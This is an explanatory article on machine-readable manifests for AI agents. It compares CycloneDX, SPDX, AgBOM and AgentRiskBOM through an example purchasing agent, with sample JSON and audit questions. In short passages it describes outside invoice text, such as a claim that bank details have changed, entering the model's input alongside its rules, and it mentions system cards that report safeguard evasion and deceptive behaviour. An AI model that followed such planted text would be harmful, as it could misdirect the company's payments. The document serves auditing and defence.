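# Machine-readable manifests for AI agents: declaring tools, memory, permissions and controls

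## What an agent manifest is and what an auditor asks of it

An agent manifest is a machine-readable file that declares an AI agent's components, permissions or controls. An agent is a language model with tools, memory and instructions attached, so it can take actions such as querying a database, sending a message or paying a bill, while a plain chatbot only returns text. Software companies already keep comparable files for ordinary programs, mainly to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Security researchers and standards bodies are now extending those files to cover agents and designing new ones. Internal auditors, customers' security teams and regulators would use them to judge agents they did not build. Their question is whether a file can show what an agent contains and what it may do.

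In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) give the example of an agent that imports a browser library. A list of software dependencies will show the library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval, run shell commands or keep sensitive data. They call this missing record of the agent's authority "capability opacity".

### The parts of an agent

For example, a mid-sized company might run a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads supplier invoices, queries the accounts database, sends email and remembers each supplier's preferences. It can also pay invoices, but a person must approve any payment above 500 euros.

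| Part | What it is | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, which produces text, including requests to use a tool | A model that an outside supplier hosts |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from whoever runs the agent | "Match every invoice to an order before paying" |
| Tools | Functions that the surrounding program runs at the model's request | Invoice reader, accounts query, email, payment |
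| Memory | Information that outlasts a single task | Supplier preferences |
| Retrieved data | Material that the program fetches for the task at hand | Invoice text, rows from the accounts database |
| Credentials | The accounts and keys under which the tools act | Database login, mailbox token, banking key |
| Controls | Measures that limit or record what the agent does | Approval above 500 euros, a log of tool calls |

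*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent differently, into a foundation model, a planning module, memory, a tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the software that runs the whole. That division suits a survey of attacks, but separate entries for credentials and controls are more useful to an auditor, because these determine how much damage a wrong action can do. Chu's categories of memory are still worth keeping: the current conversation, stores that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. The assistant's supplier preferences persist across sessions, so a false entry made today can affect a payment weeks later.

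Suppose a paper supplier sends an invoice for 740 euros. The program around the model combines the system prompt, the supplier's preferences from memory, the invoice text and the tool descriptions into one long input. A tool description is the name, input schema and text that tell the model what a tool does and how to call it. The model returns a request to look up the matching order. It cannot run the query itself, so the program passes the request to the tool, whose code logs in to the database with its own credential. The program adds the resulting rows to the model's input, and the model returns a request to pay 740 euros. The approval control blocks the payment until someone in accounts agrees. The agent then pays the supplier, emails a confirmation and saves a note to memory that this supplier wants the order number in the subject line.

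In this sequence, outside text enters the model's input along with its instructions. Chu observes that agents typically feed tool outputs back into that input without explicitly marking how far to trust them. The model receives a line in the invoice reading "our bank details have changed" alongside the company's own rules. So an auditor needs to know which outside sources reach the model, as well as which tools it can call.

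Permissions are also scattered. The accounts query may be described as read-only while the database login behind it allows changes. The assistant can then alter records if the tool's code forwards any query the model writes, but not, barring a bug, if the code accepts only a supplier's name and builds a fixed lookup from it. The agent's effective permission is what it can do given its credentials, the tool code and the limits of any sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the program runs.

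### Bills of materials, model cards and MCP

Much of the work on agent manifests builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. A component may contain subcomponents, which may have subcomponents of their own. For the purchasing assistant, an ordinary SBOM would list the library that extracts text from PDF invoices, its version, and the smaller libraries it relies on, but not the 500 euros. When someone finds a flaw in one of these libraries, the company can search the SBOM instead of the code.

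An AI-BOM extends the inventory to models, datasets and training information. ML-BOM is the term for this in CycloneDX, which along with SPDX is one of the two widely used SBOM formats. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) prefers the term "SBOM for AI". Its voluntary guidance treats this as an addition to the ordinary SBOM, which AI systems still need because they are software. The auditor of the purchasing assistant could learn from an AI-BOM which model the assistant uses, who produced that model and which earlier model it descends from.

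A model card is a document that describes a model's intended use, evaluation and limitations, sometimes with structured fields that a program can read. It describes the model in general, not a particular deployment. The developer who writes the card for the assistant's model doesn't know about the company's accounts database, and an assistant whose model passed every evaluation on its card can still hold a banking key with no spending limit.

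Agent BOMs try to fill that gap. An agent BOM is a bill of materials that also records an agent's tools, memory, permissions and controls. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, describes one in *Inspect with AgBOM* as a "structured, dynamic inventory" and builds it by extending existing standards. Dutta and Moharir's file likewise points to an SBOM or AI-BOM for software and model details, and its own fields mostly cover authority.

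Many of an agent's declarations come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to agents, though MCP is not itself a manifest format. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, developers use MCP to connect a model to outside tools and data through one shared contract instead of building a separate integration for each. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification calls the application that contains the model a host, the connector inside it a client, and the service on the other side a server. The company's accounts query could be a tool on one server, and the email tool could be on another that a different firm runs. MCP is very widely used. The maintainers' July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads of the main development kits a month.

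### Manifest, log and policy

The 500-euro rule can exist in the company's systems in several forms, and an auditor who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion. In a manifest, it is a field declaring that payments above 500 euros need approval. As an enforced policy, it is a mechanism such as code in the payment service that blocks a 740-euro payment until an approval arrives. In a log, it is an entry showing that a particular employee approved a particular payment at 10:42 on a Tuesday. Deleting either the manifest or the code leaves the other unchanged, so the manifest can still list the rule after the payment service has stopped enforcing it.

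The rule may also appear in the system prompt, as an instruction never to pay more than 500 euros without asking. This is weaker than a policy because it works only as long as the model follows it, and the invoice with the changed bank details shows how other text can influence the model against it.

OWASP makes the same distinction. Its *Agent Observability Standard*, still a work in progress, calls for a bill of materials, an audit trail and inline controls. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* distinguishes between what agents are and can access, what they did and why, and the ability to control them at runtime. Dutta and Moharir state that their format does not replace logs or, by itself, prevent attacks. They say investigators can use it after an incident to compare what the agent did with the authority it was supposed to have.

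Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are declarations that enforce nothing. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the host can use the label to decide, for example, when to ask the user for confirmation. According to a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every such label is a hint that is not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust. A "read-only" label on the accounts query is therefore a claim by the tool's author, and the database login may still allow writes.

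Enforcement requires something that can intercept the call. Under the July 2026 specification, MCP requests over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint through which the company routes its traffic) can authorise or refuse them without reading the rest of the request. A gateway that reads only the tool's name could block the payment tool entirely, but to allow a payment of 400 euros and refuse one of 740, it would also have to read the call's arguments.

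A benchmark measures how an agent behaves on selected tasks, as Dutta and Moharir point out, while a bill of materials describes the configuration a company has deployed. An auditor deciding whether to let this assistant access this database needs to know the assistant's configuration, however well the model scored on benchmarks.

### Five audit questions

For the purchasing assistant, or any other agent, an auditor's work comes down to five questions.

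1. What is in the agent? The auditor wants the model and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the software libraries and the outside services on which they depend.
2. What can it do without a person? The assistant can pay 499 euros alone. Can it do so forty times in a day, or split one large invoice into several small payments?
3. What can it see and keep? The accounts database may hold salaries as well as invoices, and the memory may retain more about a supplier's staff than anyone intended.
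4. Is the declaration true of the system now running?
5. Could an investigator reconstruct an incident? If 740 euros went to the wrong account, someone would need the invoice, the model's request, the approval and the contents of memory at the time.

Dutta and Moharir drew up a similar list of review questions for their format. It covers action without a human, effects on external systems, access to sensitive data, reconstruction of incidents and the choice of controls. The list has no direct match for the fourth question here, but the closest is whether reviewers can catch risky changes before deployment. Their method for catching them is to compare one version of the file with the next. To test it, they took files describing 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their software identified all 33.

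That is a good result for comparing files, but the changes were in the declarations themselves. If someone had given the running agent a new tool without updating its file, the comparison would have shown no difference. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations.

A well-designed manifest could in principle contain the answers to the first three questions. No manifest can settle the fourth on its own, because the auditor has to compare it with the live system's configuration, the database login's actual rights, or the log. For the fifth, a manifest can state which events the system logs and how long it keeps those records, but the evidence is in the logs. The investigator will also want the version of the manifest that applied on the day, so someone has to have kept it.

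### Completeness, accuracy and currency

A manifest can fail the fourth question in at least three ways. It is incomplete if it leaves out something the agent has, such as the email tool. It is inaccurate if an entry is false, for example if it lists the database login as read-only when the login can also write. It is out of date if the system has changed since the author wrote it, for example if a manager raises the approval limit in the payment service to 2,000 euros and nobody updates the file. Each case produces a mismatch, which is a difference at one moment between what the manifest declares and what the system implements or does. Drift is a mismatch that appears because the agent or its parts changed after the declaration.

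CISA's guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) has separate practices for completeness, accuracy and currency. For completeness, an SBOM should cover all components, including indirect dependencies at every depth, so that a company can conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect it if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. Likewise, an auditor who finds no tool for changing supplier bank details in an assistant's manifest can conclude that the assistant has none only if the manifest is complete. For accuracy, SBOM authors should correct errors promptly, and for currency, they should issue a new SBOM for each new version or update of the software. Authors should also state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, which a blank field would not show.

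Accuracy is probably the easiest of the three to check, at least by sample. The auditor picks an entry and tests it, for instance by trying to write to a copy of the database with the assistant's login. Checking completeness requires a search for things that nobody wrote down, and search tools can give different results even for ordinary software. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* cites a 2023 study in which researchers ran six SBOM generators on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the tools could produce different dependency lists for the same project. The finding holds only for those projects and tool versions. Parts of an agent may be even harder to list, because a Java library has a name and a version number, while a paragraph in a system prompt may have neither.

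Agents differ most from ordinary software in how their manifests go out of date. A program normally changes when its maker issues a release, which is a natural time to produce a new SBOM, but an agent can change without a release. Dutta and Moharir note that an agent can gain a tool with write access, a broader credential or persistent memory, or have an approval rule relaxed, while its model, application code and dependency inventory stay the same. If an outside firm runs the email server, that firm can also rewrite a tool description without telling the company. CISA describes a related problem in cloud software, where a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both the producer and the operator, and mentions snapshots on request as one way to cope.

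A digital signature gives assurance about who signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but it fixes none of these failures. CISA leaves checks for accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the scope of its minimum elements. A signed manifest that omits the email tool is still incomplete, though the auditor knows whom to ask about it.

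## What software bills of materials, ML-BOMs and model cards record

SPDX and CycloneDX are older than language-model agents, and their maintainers have since added fields for models and datasets. A program can reliably compare and check only the facts it can find, so an auditor of the purchasing assistant needs to know which facts about it have their own field. Both formats have a field for the PDF library but none for the 500-euro rule.

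### The CycloneDX 1.7 object model

CycloneDX started in the OWASP community in 2017. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the formal text of version 1.7. It is also the second edition of the standard ECMA-424, which was adopted in December 2025. The specification uses JSON, a text format that nests named values inside one another, with a single root object containing everything else.

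The field tables in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* require only two fields in the root object, one that identifies the file as CycloneDX and one that gives the version of the specification. The date, the serial number and even the list of components are optional. A file with just those two fields can therefore pass validation, a software check that a file has the required fields and values of the right type.

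| Object | What it records | What each entry must have |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | When and how someone made the file, and the product it describes | Nothing |
| Components | Libraries, files, models, datasets, devices | A type and a name |
| Services | Outside interfaces that the software may call | A name |
| Dependencies | Which component or service relies on which | A reference to the item |
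| Compositions | How complete a list is | A completeness value |
| Model card (inside a model component) | Training, test results, intended use, limitations | Nothing |
| Formulation | How someone built, trained or deployed a component | Nothing, though each workflow inside it needs identifiers and a task type |
| Properties | Any name and value | A name |

Every component has one of 13 types, including library, application, file, data, machine-learning-model and cryptographic-asset, which covers keys, tokens and secrets. There is no type for an agent, a tool, a prompt or a memory store. Ecma International tells authors to classify software as an application when nothing more specific fits, so the purchasing assistant is classified as an application. Only machine-learning-model components may have a model card, so there is no structured place to record the intended uses and limitations of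 the assistant as a whole.

The closest thing in CycloneDX to an agent's tools is a service, which it describes as an external API that the software may call. An entry can give the service's address, whether it requires a login, whether calls cross a trust boundary, and the sensitivity and direction of the data. Calls to the email server that another firm runs would cross a trust boundary. If one server offers both a lookup tool and a delete tool, the author can list them as two services, but neither entry has a field for what the tool changes. The `tools` field in the metadata lists the programs that produced the bill of materials, not the agent's tools.

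An author can mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown, and can specify that an incomplete list covers only first-party or only third-party items. The metadata can also give the stage at which the data was collected, from "design" for planned parts to "operations" for parts now running. An auditor of a live agent would want data from the operations stage. Ecma International notes that the standard defines no way to enforce accuracy or completeness, so readers have to trust the author for all of this information.

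Formulation breaks work down into workflows, tasks and steps. It can hold a declared formula, for reproducing the work, alongside an observed one, which records what took place. An auditor could compare the two, but they cover only how someone made or deployed a component. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, uses formulation to describe a training run, listing the container image, the software libraries and the graphics processor. The assistant handles a 740-euro invoice long after that, so formulation doesn't cover it.

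Version 1.7 also added citations. OWASP explained at the release that authors can use them to declare where information came from and who is responsible for it. An auditor could learn from them that a scanner supplied the list of libraries while a manager typed in the approval limit, and that the two entries therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

### The AI and Dataset profiles of SPDX 3

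SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, arranges similar information as a graph, in which named relationships such as "depends on" or "trained on" connect packages, files, people and organisations. Version 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024 with new AI and Dataset profiles, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). A profile is a set of classes and rules for one subject, and a file can conform to several. A draft by ISO (2026) would make version 3.0 an international standard.

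The AI profile in SPDX requires a package for a model or AI system to have a supplier, version, release time, download location and purpose. The properties specific to AI are all optional (SPDX sets their minimum number of appearances to zero). They include the type of model, its hyperparameters (settings its developers chose), information about training, metrics, limitations, energy consumption and the use of sensitive personal information.

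One of these optional properties, `autonomyType`, records whether the system can decide or act without human involvement. Its possible values are yes, no and no assertion. The correct value for the purchasing assistant is yes, because it can pay 499 euros without approval, although it waits for approval at 740 euros. The value would also be yes for an assistant with no approval rule. SPDX working notes list a proposed `automationLevel` property, which might allow finer distinctions.

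SPDX's core also has a class named SoftwareAgent, for a program with authority to act on a system. In practice, it mainly identifies the software that created or supplied something, and it has no fields for the limits of the program's authority.

SPDX's AI profile has an optional property for the results of a safety risk assessment, with categories taken from an EU method for general product safety. According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page, these differ from the categories proposed for the EU AI Act, so an auditor who finds "high" in this field cannot tell from it whether the system is high-risk under the Act.

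SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires only one dataset-specific property, the type of data. Optional properties cover size, known bias, how the data was collected, whether it includes sensitive personal information, and methods of access. The profile could be stretched to describe the accounts database, but not to record which rows the assistant's login can reach.

The Dataset profile's own conformance rules concern licences. Each dataset must have exactly one declared licence, which the supplier states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the author of the SPDX file determines after investigating. The two can differ. SPDX's *AI* profile also requires exactly one concluded licence for each AI package. SPDX 3.0 has no such pair for permissions, but an auditor of agents could use one, recording both what the supplier declares about the database login and what a reviewer found when trying to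 write to the database with it.

In January 2026, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing and warned that some features may change or be removed before the final release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new Service profile for cloud systems, which a list of packages cannot adequately describe. The profile can cover deployment configuration and security monitoring. The number of relationship types rises from 59 to 76. The planned scope of the second release candidate includes agentic AI security and a profile for threats and controls. If the agentic AI security work succeeds, SPDX may be able to record approval rules in dedicated fields. Bennet's slides give no field names for this work, so an auditor cannot use it yet.

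### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. The card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as groups of people or types of camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper emphasizes reporting results separately for different groups, because a good average can hide poor results for one of them.

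OWASP describes the model cards on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, as mostly unstructured text. The CycloneDX model card object sorts similar content into three parts. Model parameters cover the learning approach, task, architecture and datasets. Quantitative analysis holds test scores and charts. Considerations cover users, use cases, technical limitations, performance trade-offs, ethics, fairness and energy use. The object's original design drew heavily on a TensorFlow toolkit that its maintainers have since archived, and OWASP says the community plans significant improvements.

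Some of these fields are easy for a program to read. The learning approach must be one of five values, and energy figures have fixed units. Limitations, use cases and most of the other considerations are free text.

Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, and some of these cards are more than a hundred pages long. A system card typically reports tests for dangerous capabilities, testers' attempts to get around the safeguards, cases of deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour, and the measures the laboratory took before release. This is closer to what an agent's auditor wants, because some of the tests give the model tools. But the tools are the laboratory's and may differ from the agent's, and the card is written for people to read. A CycloneDX file can link to a system card as an external reference, but the link does not record the card's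 findings in machine-readable fields.

OWASP's sample entries for Qwen-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, show how contradictions in prose can pass validation. A property gives the model's context length, the longest text it can handle at once, as 8,192 tokens. A sample limitation gives the native context as 32,768 tokens, and a sample use case relies on a window of 128,000 tokens. OWASP presents some of these entries as typical of a model this size, not as a record of Qwen-7B itself. But a company could put all three figures in one file and it would pass validation, because two of them appear in sentences.

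Statements about behaviour are harder to check. One of the same sample statements is that the model has a documented gap in following complex multi-step instructions. A sentence in a model card usually gives none of the details needed to test this automatically: which instructions count as complex, how many attempts to make, what failure rate counts as a gap, and which model version, system prompt and tools to use. Changing any of the last three can change the result.

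Numbers can also be wrong. In another sample, OWASP records that Qwen-7B scored 58.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72, which is far above the score. Someone apparently centred the 0.72 margin on 95, the confidence level in percent, instead of on the score, which would have given 57.48 to 58.92. A validator accepts these values because the format stores the score and both bounds as plain text.

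The same validator would reject other parts of the guide's sample code, which OWASP calls pseudocode. The guide gives a manufacturer as a string, but the standard requires an object. The guide also misspells the root field `compositions` as `composition`. CycloneDX allows no unlisted fields in the root object, so the validator would reject the misspelled field, although it would accept the impossible interval.

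### The purchasing assistant as a CycloneDX file

Suppose the company deletes the assistant's notes on each supplier after 180 days. A shortened file for the assistant, leaving out the email and payment services, could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [ { "phase": "operations" } ],
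    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "purchasing-assistant",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "buyer:approval-above-eur", "value": "500" },
        { "name": "buyer:memory-retention-days", "value": "180" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "pdf",
      "name": "pdf-reader", "version": "5.1.2" },
    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "model",
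      "name": "supplier-model", "version": "2026-10" },
    { "type": "file", "bom-ref": "prompt",
      "name": "system-prompt.txt" }
  ],
  "services": [
    { "bom-ref": "accounts", "name": "accounts-database",
      "authenticated": true,
      "data": [ { "flow": "outbound",
                  "classification": "confidential" } ] }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant",
      "dependsOn": [ "pdf", "model", "prompt", "accounts" ] }
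  ]
}
```

CycloneDX has dedicated fields for the library, the model and the database. Any program that reads the format can find the PDF reader, read its version number (5.1.2) and look for known flaws in it. The database entry declares that the service requires a login and that confidential data flows out of it.

The system prompt fits less well into a bill of materials. It can be listed as a file component with a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents that an auditor can use to confirm that the prompt in use is the one listed. The prompt's instructions can't be read from the hash. OWASP recommends listing prompt templates as components too, but its example records only the name of the template's format.

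The approval limit and the retention period have no fields, so they go into properties under names that the company made up.

| Fact | Where it goes | What the file leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PDF library | Component | Little that matters here |
| Model | Component, with an optional model card | How the model behaves with this company's tools |
| System prompt | File component, with a hash | What the instructions are |
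| Accounts database | Service | Whether the login can also write |
| Banking key | Cryptographic asset | Which payments the key allows |
| Approval above 500 euros | Property | Which tool the rule covers, who approves and what enforces it |
| Notes deleted after 180 days | Property | What the notes contain and who can change them |
| Invoice text in the model's input | No field | That outside text arrives alongside the instructions |

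Most of the missing information concerns how the parts relate to one another. The file shows that the assistant depends on the accounts database, but it has no standard way to record that the query tool uses a particular login, that the login has write access, or that the payment tool must wait for approval. An auditor needs those connections to work out the effective permission. Moving the 500-euro property from the assistant to the payment service would suggest which tool it covers, but a reader would still have to guess that from its position.

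Someone could easily read too much into an entry in the data-flow field. "Outbound" means that data leaves the database, which happens in every lookup, but the login may still have write access.

### Why free-form properties fail an auditor

A CycloneDX property is a name with an optional value, both plain text. Ecma International describes properties as a way to include data that the standard does not officially support. A property can hold almost any fact, including the company's entire payment policy.

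An auditor will have trouble comparing files from different suppliers if they record the same rule differently. Suppose three suppliers sell payment agents that all need a person's approval above 500 euros. One supplier writes `buyer:approval-above-eur` with the value 500. Another writes `hitl.payment.min` with the value 50000, because its software counts in cents. A third writes `human_review` with the value "large payments only". All three files are valid. A program that searches for the first name will find it in only one file, and the search won't show whether the other two agents have no approval rule or describe it in other words. If someone adds the second name to the program but not the unit, it will report a limit of 50,000 euros.

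The standard also allows several properties with the same name and different values. If a manager added a new approval limit and forgot to remove the old one, the file could list both 500 and 2,000 euros and still pass validation. A file that names the limit but gives no value would also pass.

Comparing versions also becomes less reliable. Dutta and Moharir's comparison software had the advantage of reading files in their own format, which has set fields. If a supplier renames a property, a similar program would report one control removed and another added, even though the agent has not changed.

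Shared property names would help, and CycloneDX publishes a list of them, the Property Taxonomy. Registration is optional, but OWASP advises companies to register their own prefix. The project has reserved the prefix `cdx:ai-ml` for facts about models. These prefixes determine who may define a name, but the validator still treats the value as text.

Even the official guide is inconsistent. Its sample code uses a property called `tune_method` to record how developers adapted a model after its first training, but the explanation below calls it `tune_methods`. The sample repeats the property for a model with two such methods, but lists a model's six languages in a single property, separated by commas. People can easily understand both formats, but developers have to write programs that handle each one.

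Converting the file to SPDX would not solve the problem. SPDX 3.0 has an extension that carries over CycloneDX properties as name-value pairs, so the cents and the euros would remain unchanged.

### Extending the formats or adding a new one

Those who favor keeping the existing formats can argue that these have already been extended to cover new fields. CycloneDX has extension points throughout, and the project maintains extensions that are useful to the wider community and encourages others for particular industries. SPDX added AI through profiles, which *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* presents as a way to cover new fields without losing interoperability. More than 250 tools already supported CycloneDX when OWASP released version 1.7. A company that already produces SBOMs could add its agents to the same files, and a security team searching for a vulnerable PDF library would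 immediately see which agents use it.

Under this approach, which CycloneDX 1.7 does not prevent, a working group would agree on a name for the approval limit, a currency, how to point to the tool and what a missing entry means. It would then publish a second validator for these rules, to be used alongside the ordinary one.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, field by field, with a framework for collecting evidence about the security of AI models, and reports minimal overlap with CycloneDX. Neither format explicitly provides for evidence such as the rules on how a program loads model files or the results of probing a running model. But the comparison covered an older CycloneDX version and evidence about models, so it does not measure how well either format could record an agent's permissions. The paper also proposes extending the existing formats,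 with SPDX 3.0 as the main export target for now.

A stronger objection is that the approval rule fits poorly into CycloneDX properties. A useful record would give the amount, the currency, the tool, the approver and the place where the company enforces the limit. CycloneDX properties would hold these as five pieces of text, with a convention for joining them. An assistant with one limit for known suppliers and another for new ones would need two such sets and a way to keep them apart. By then the working group would have designed a new data structure inside text fields. The many existing CycloneDX tools could store that structure but not interpret it, which weakens one of the main reasons for staying with the format.

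Agreed properties with their own validator would probably be enough for simple facts, such as a retention period in days, but permissions that depend on conditions need objects that can refer to tools, credentials and people. SPDX is better suited to adding such objects, because a profile can define new classes and relationships along with rules for checking them, though the current AI profile does not do so for permissions. CycloneDX would need a new version of its specification to add them, and OWASP is already working on version 2.0.

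## Formats designed for agents

Neither CycloneDX 1.7 nor SPDX 3.0 has a dedicated field for the purchasing assistant's approval rule. Three newer designs are meant to describe agents more fully. OWASP's AgBOM writes an agent's inventory into the existing formats. AgentRiskBOM, which Dutta and Moharir published in June 2026, is a separate file that links to existing bills of materials. CycloneDX 2.0 would add permissions and behaviour to the standard itself.

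### AgBOM's inventory

AgBOM is part of OWASP's Agent Observability Standard. OWASP chose to use existing formats because good ones were already available. It plans versions of AgBOM for CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID (an ISO format for tags that identify software). Only the CycloneDX version has reached a working draft, and OWASP lists the other two as "help wanted".

An AgBOM covers ordinary software packages, models, tools, memory, knowledge sources and what OWASP calls capabilities. Capabilities include the MCP servers the agent uses, other agents it has found, and agent cards, which are files that describe an agent to other agents. A tool entry has a name, a description and an address. A memory entry has details such as the store's type, size and path.

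For the purchasing assistant, an AgBOM would show an auditor the four tools, the MCP servers behind the accounts query and the email tool, and where the supplier preferences are stored. OWASP's list of parameters has no field for the credential a tool uses, what the tool may change, or whether a person must approve the call. It includes the size of a memory store but not how long notes stay there, so the 180-day rule has no field here either. It also omits the system prompt. An auditor could therefore learn most of what is in the agent from an AgBOM, but little about what the agent can do without a person involved.

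AgBOM handles change better than a file that a company regenerates only at each release. OWASP calls for an update whenever a tool, model, memory store, knowledge source, MCP server or other agent is added, removed or changes its capabilities. If the firm behind the email server added a tool for deleting messages, the company would need a new AgBOM. It probably wouldn't need one if a manager raised the approval limit to 2,000 euros, because controls aren't among the triggers. The software that generates the file also has to detect the change. If the outside firm rewrote the code behind a tool without changing its name, description or address, the inventory might look the same.

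### Does OWASP's example validate?

OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, which is marked as a work in progress, contains a complete sample file. The sample describes an agent that summarises financial information and has a web search tool and a Python evaluator, which runs short programs. The file is labelled as CycloneDX 1.6 but fails validation against the CycloneDX project's schema for that version. The schema permits only 13 component types and no unlisted fields in the root object, and the sample breaks these rules four times.

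| In the sample | Why it fails | Nearest valid form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, with type `service` | Not a permitted component type | Type `application`, or an entry in the separate list of services |
| The web search, with type `tool` | Not a permitted component type | An entry in the list of services |
| The Python evaluator, with type `tool` | Not a permitted component type | Type `application` |
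| A root field called `signatures` | Not a permitted root field | `signature`, in the format that the standard prescribes |

Declaring version 1.7 instead would not help, because ECMA-424 permits the same 13 component types for that version and adds only one root field, `citations`.

A developer could correct all four errors in an afternoon, and mistakes are normal in a draft. Until someone does, a company that copies the sample will produce files its SBOM software may refuse to import. This fault is more serious in AgBOM than it would be in a new format, because the main reason to extend CycloneDX is that so many programs already read it.

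Correcting the types would still leave most of the information about the agent in free-form properties, of which the sample has 17. One gives the model as `gpt-4-32k`. CycloneDX has had a component type for models since before AgBOM existed, but the sample doesn't use it, so a program that searches the file for machine-learning models would find none. Another property gives the web search a `scope` of "read-only". CycloneDX components already have a `scope` field, which records whether the software needs the component at runtime and is unrelated to permissions.

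The name `memoryLimitMB` appears twice. For the Python evaluator, its value is 128, and it presumably limits the computer memory a program can use. For the agent, its value is 2048, and it comes right after the agent's memory store, so it could instead limit stored notes. A person might guess correctly from the context, but a program that compares agents by this property could not tell the two meanings apart.

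The sample also has a `compliance` property with the value "SOC2, GDPR", which refers to a type of security audit and the EU's data protection law. It doesn't identify an auditor or link to any evidence. The `declarations` object in CycloneDX 1.6 is better suited to this because it lets an assessor connect a claim to a requirement, attach evidence for and against the claim, and give a confidence score between 0 and 1.

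### AgentRiskBOM's separate layer

The file Dutta and Moharir designed follows a JSON Schema, which specifies the fields a file may contain and the type of value each takes. A tool's permissions therefore have a defined place instead of going under an invented property name. The fields fall into ten groups, shown here with the purchasing assistant as an example.

| Field group | What it records | For the purchasing assistant |
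|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, importance to the business | Accounts department, pays invoices |
| Model | Provider, version, hosting, link to an AI-BOM | A model that an outside supplier hosts |
| Prompts and policy | Prompt hashes, control of changes, trusted inputs | Hash of the system prompt, invoices listed as untrusted |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | A payment tool that moves money |
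| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, retention, retrieval logs | Supplier preferences, kept for 180 days |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, network access, sandbox | No browser or shell |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approvals, emergency stop | Approval for large payments |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust | Not applicable |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and memory writes | Tool calls logged |
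| Provenance | Who or what made the file, when, signature, linked BOMs | Link to the assistant's SBOM |

Authors can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another file. Dutta and Moharir included these options because they expect companies to reject any format that requires their full prompts or raw credentials. The options are more informative than a blank, but there is no separate option for information that a supplier knows and withholds, which CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish from unknown information.

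The format comes with a small command-line program that validates files, compares versions, calculates a risk score and recommends controls based on fixed rules. For example, if an agent has persistent memory and handles sensitive data, the program recommends retention limits, retrieval logs, redaction and access control. If an agent communicates with the outside world, it recommends approval before sending and a list of permitted domains. The purchasing assistant emails suppliers without approval, so its auditor could use the second rule to raise the missing approval step with the company.

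A separate layer adds maintenance work. The model's version appears in both the AgentRiskBOM file and the AI-BOM it links to. If the company upgrades the model and regenerates only the AI-BOM, the two files will list different versions, and a validator that checks each file alone will pass both. Ordinary CycloneDX software also won't read the new file. Dutta and Moharir suggest that standards bodies could eventually adopt their format as an agent profile that refers to existing BOMs. SPDX already uses profiles to cover new subjects, so the choice between a new layer and an extension may be temporary.

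Chu's April 2026 survey of agent security also comes with a schema for an agent BOM, a validator and 12 unit tests. The tests check that small pieces of code work as intended, which helps anyone building on the validator, but they don't show that a file matches a running agent.

### AgentRiskBOM's coverage results

Dutta and Moharir tested their format on 13 open-source agents of three types. Some, such as Aider and OpenHands, write code. Others, such as PrivateGPT, retrieve documents before they answer, and the rest, such as CrewAI and AutoGen, coordinate several agents. All 13 files passed validation, and for each type of agent the field groups were on average more than 75% complete.

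So the fields suit quite different agents, which is a real result for a new format. However, a complete file can still be inaccurate, and the experiments did not compare the files with running copies of the agents. The files also describe open-source projects rather than specific deployments. Whoever installs AutoGPT chooses its credentials and the data it can reach, and the format is meant to record both.

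For their main comparison, Dutta and Moharir listed 16 things a bill of materials (BOM) might record about an agent. They gave each type of BOM one point for each item with a native field and half a point for each item covered partially or indirectly. The SBOM scored 1.0, the AI-BOM 1.5, the ML-BOM 2.0 and AgentRiskBOM 14.0.

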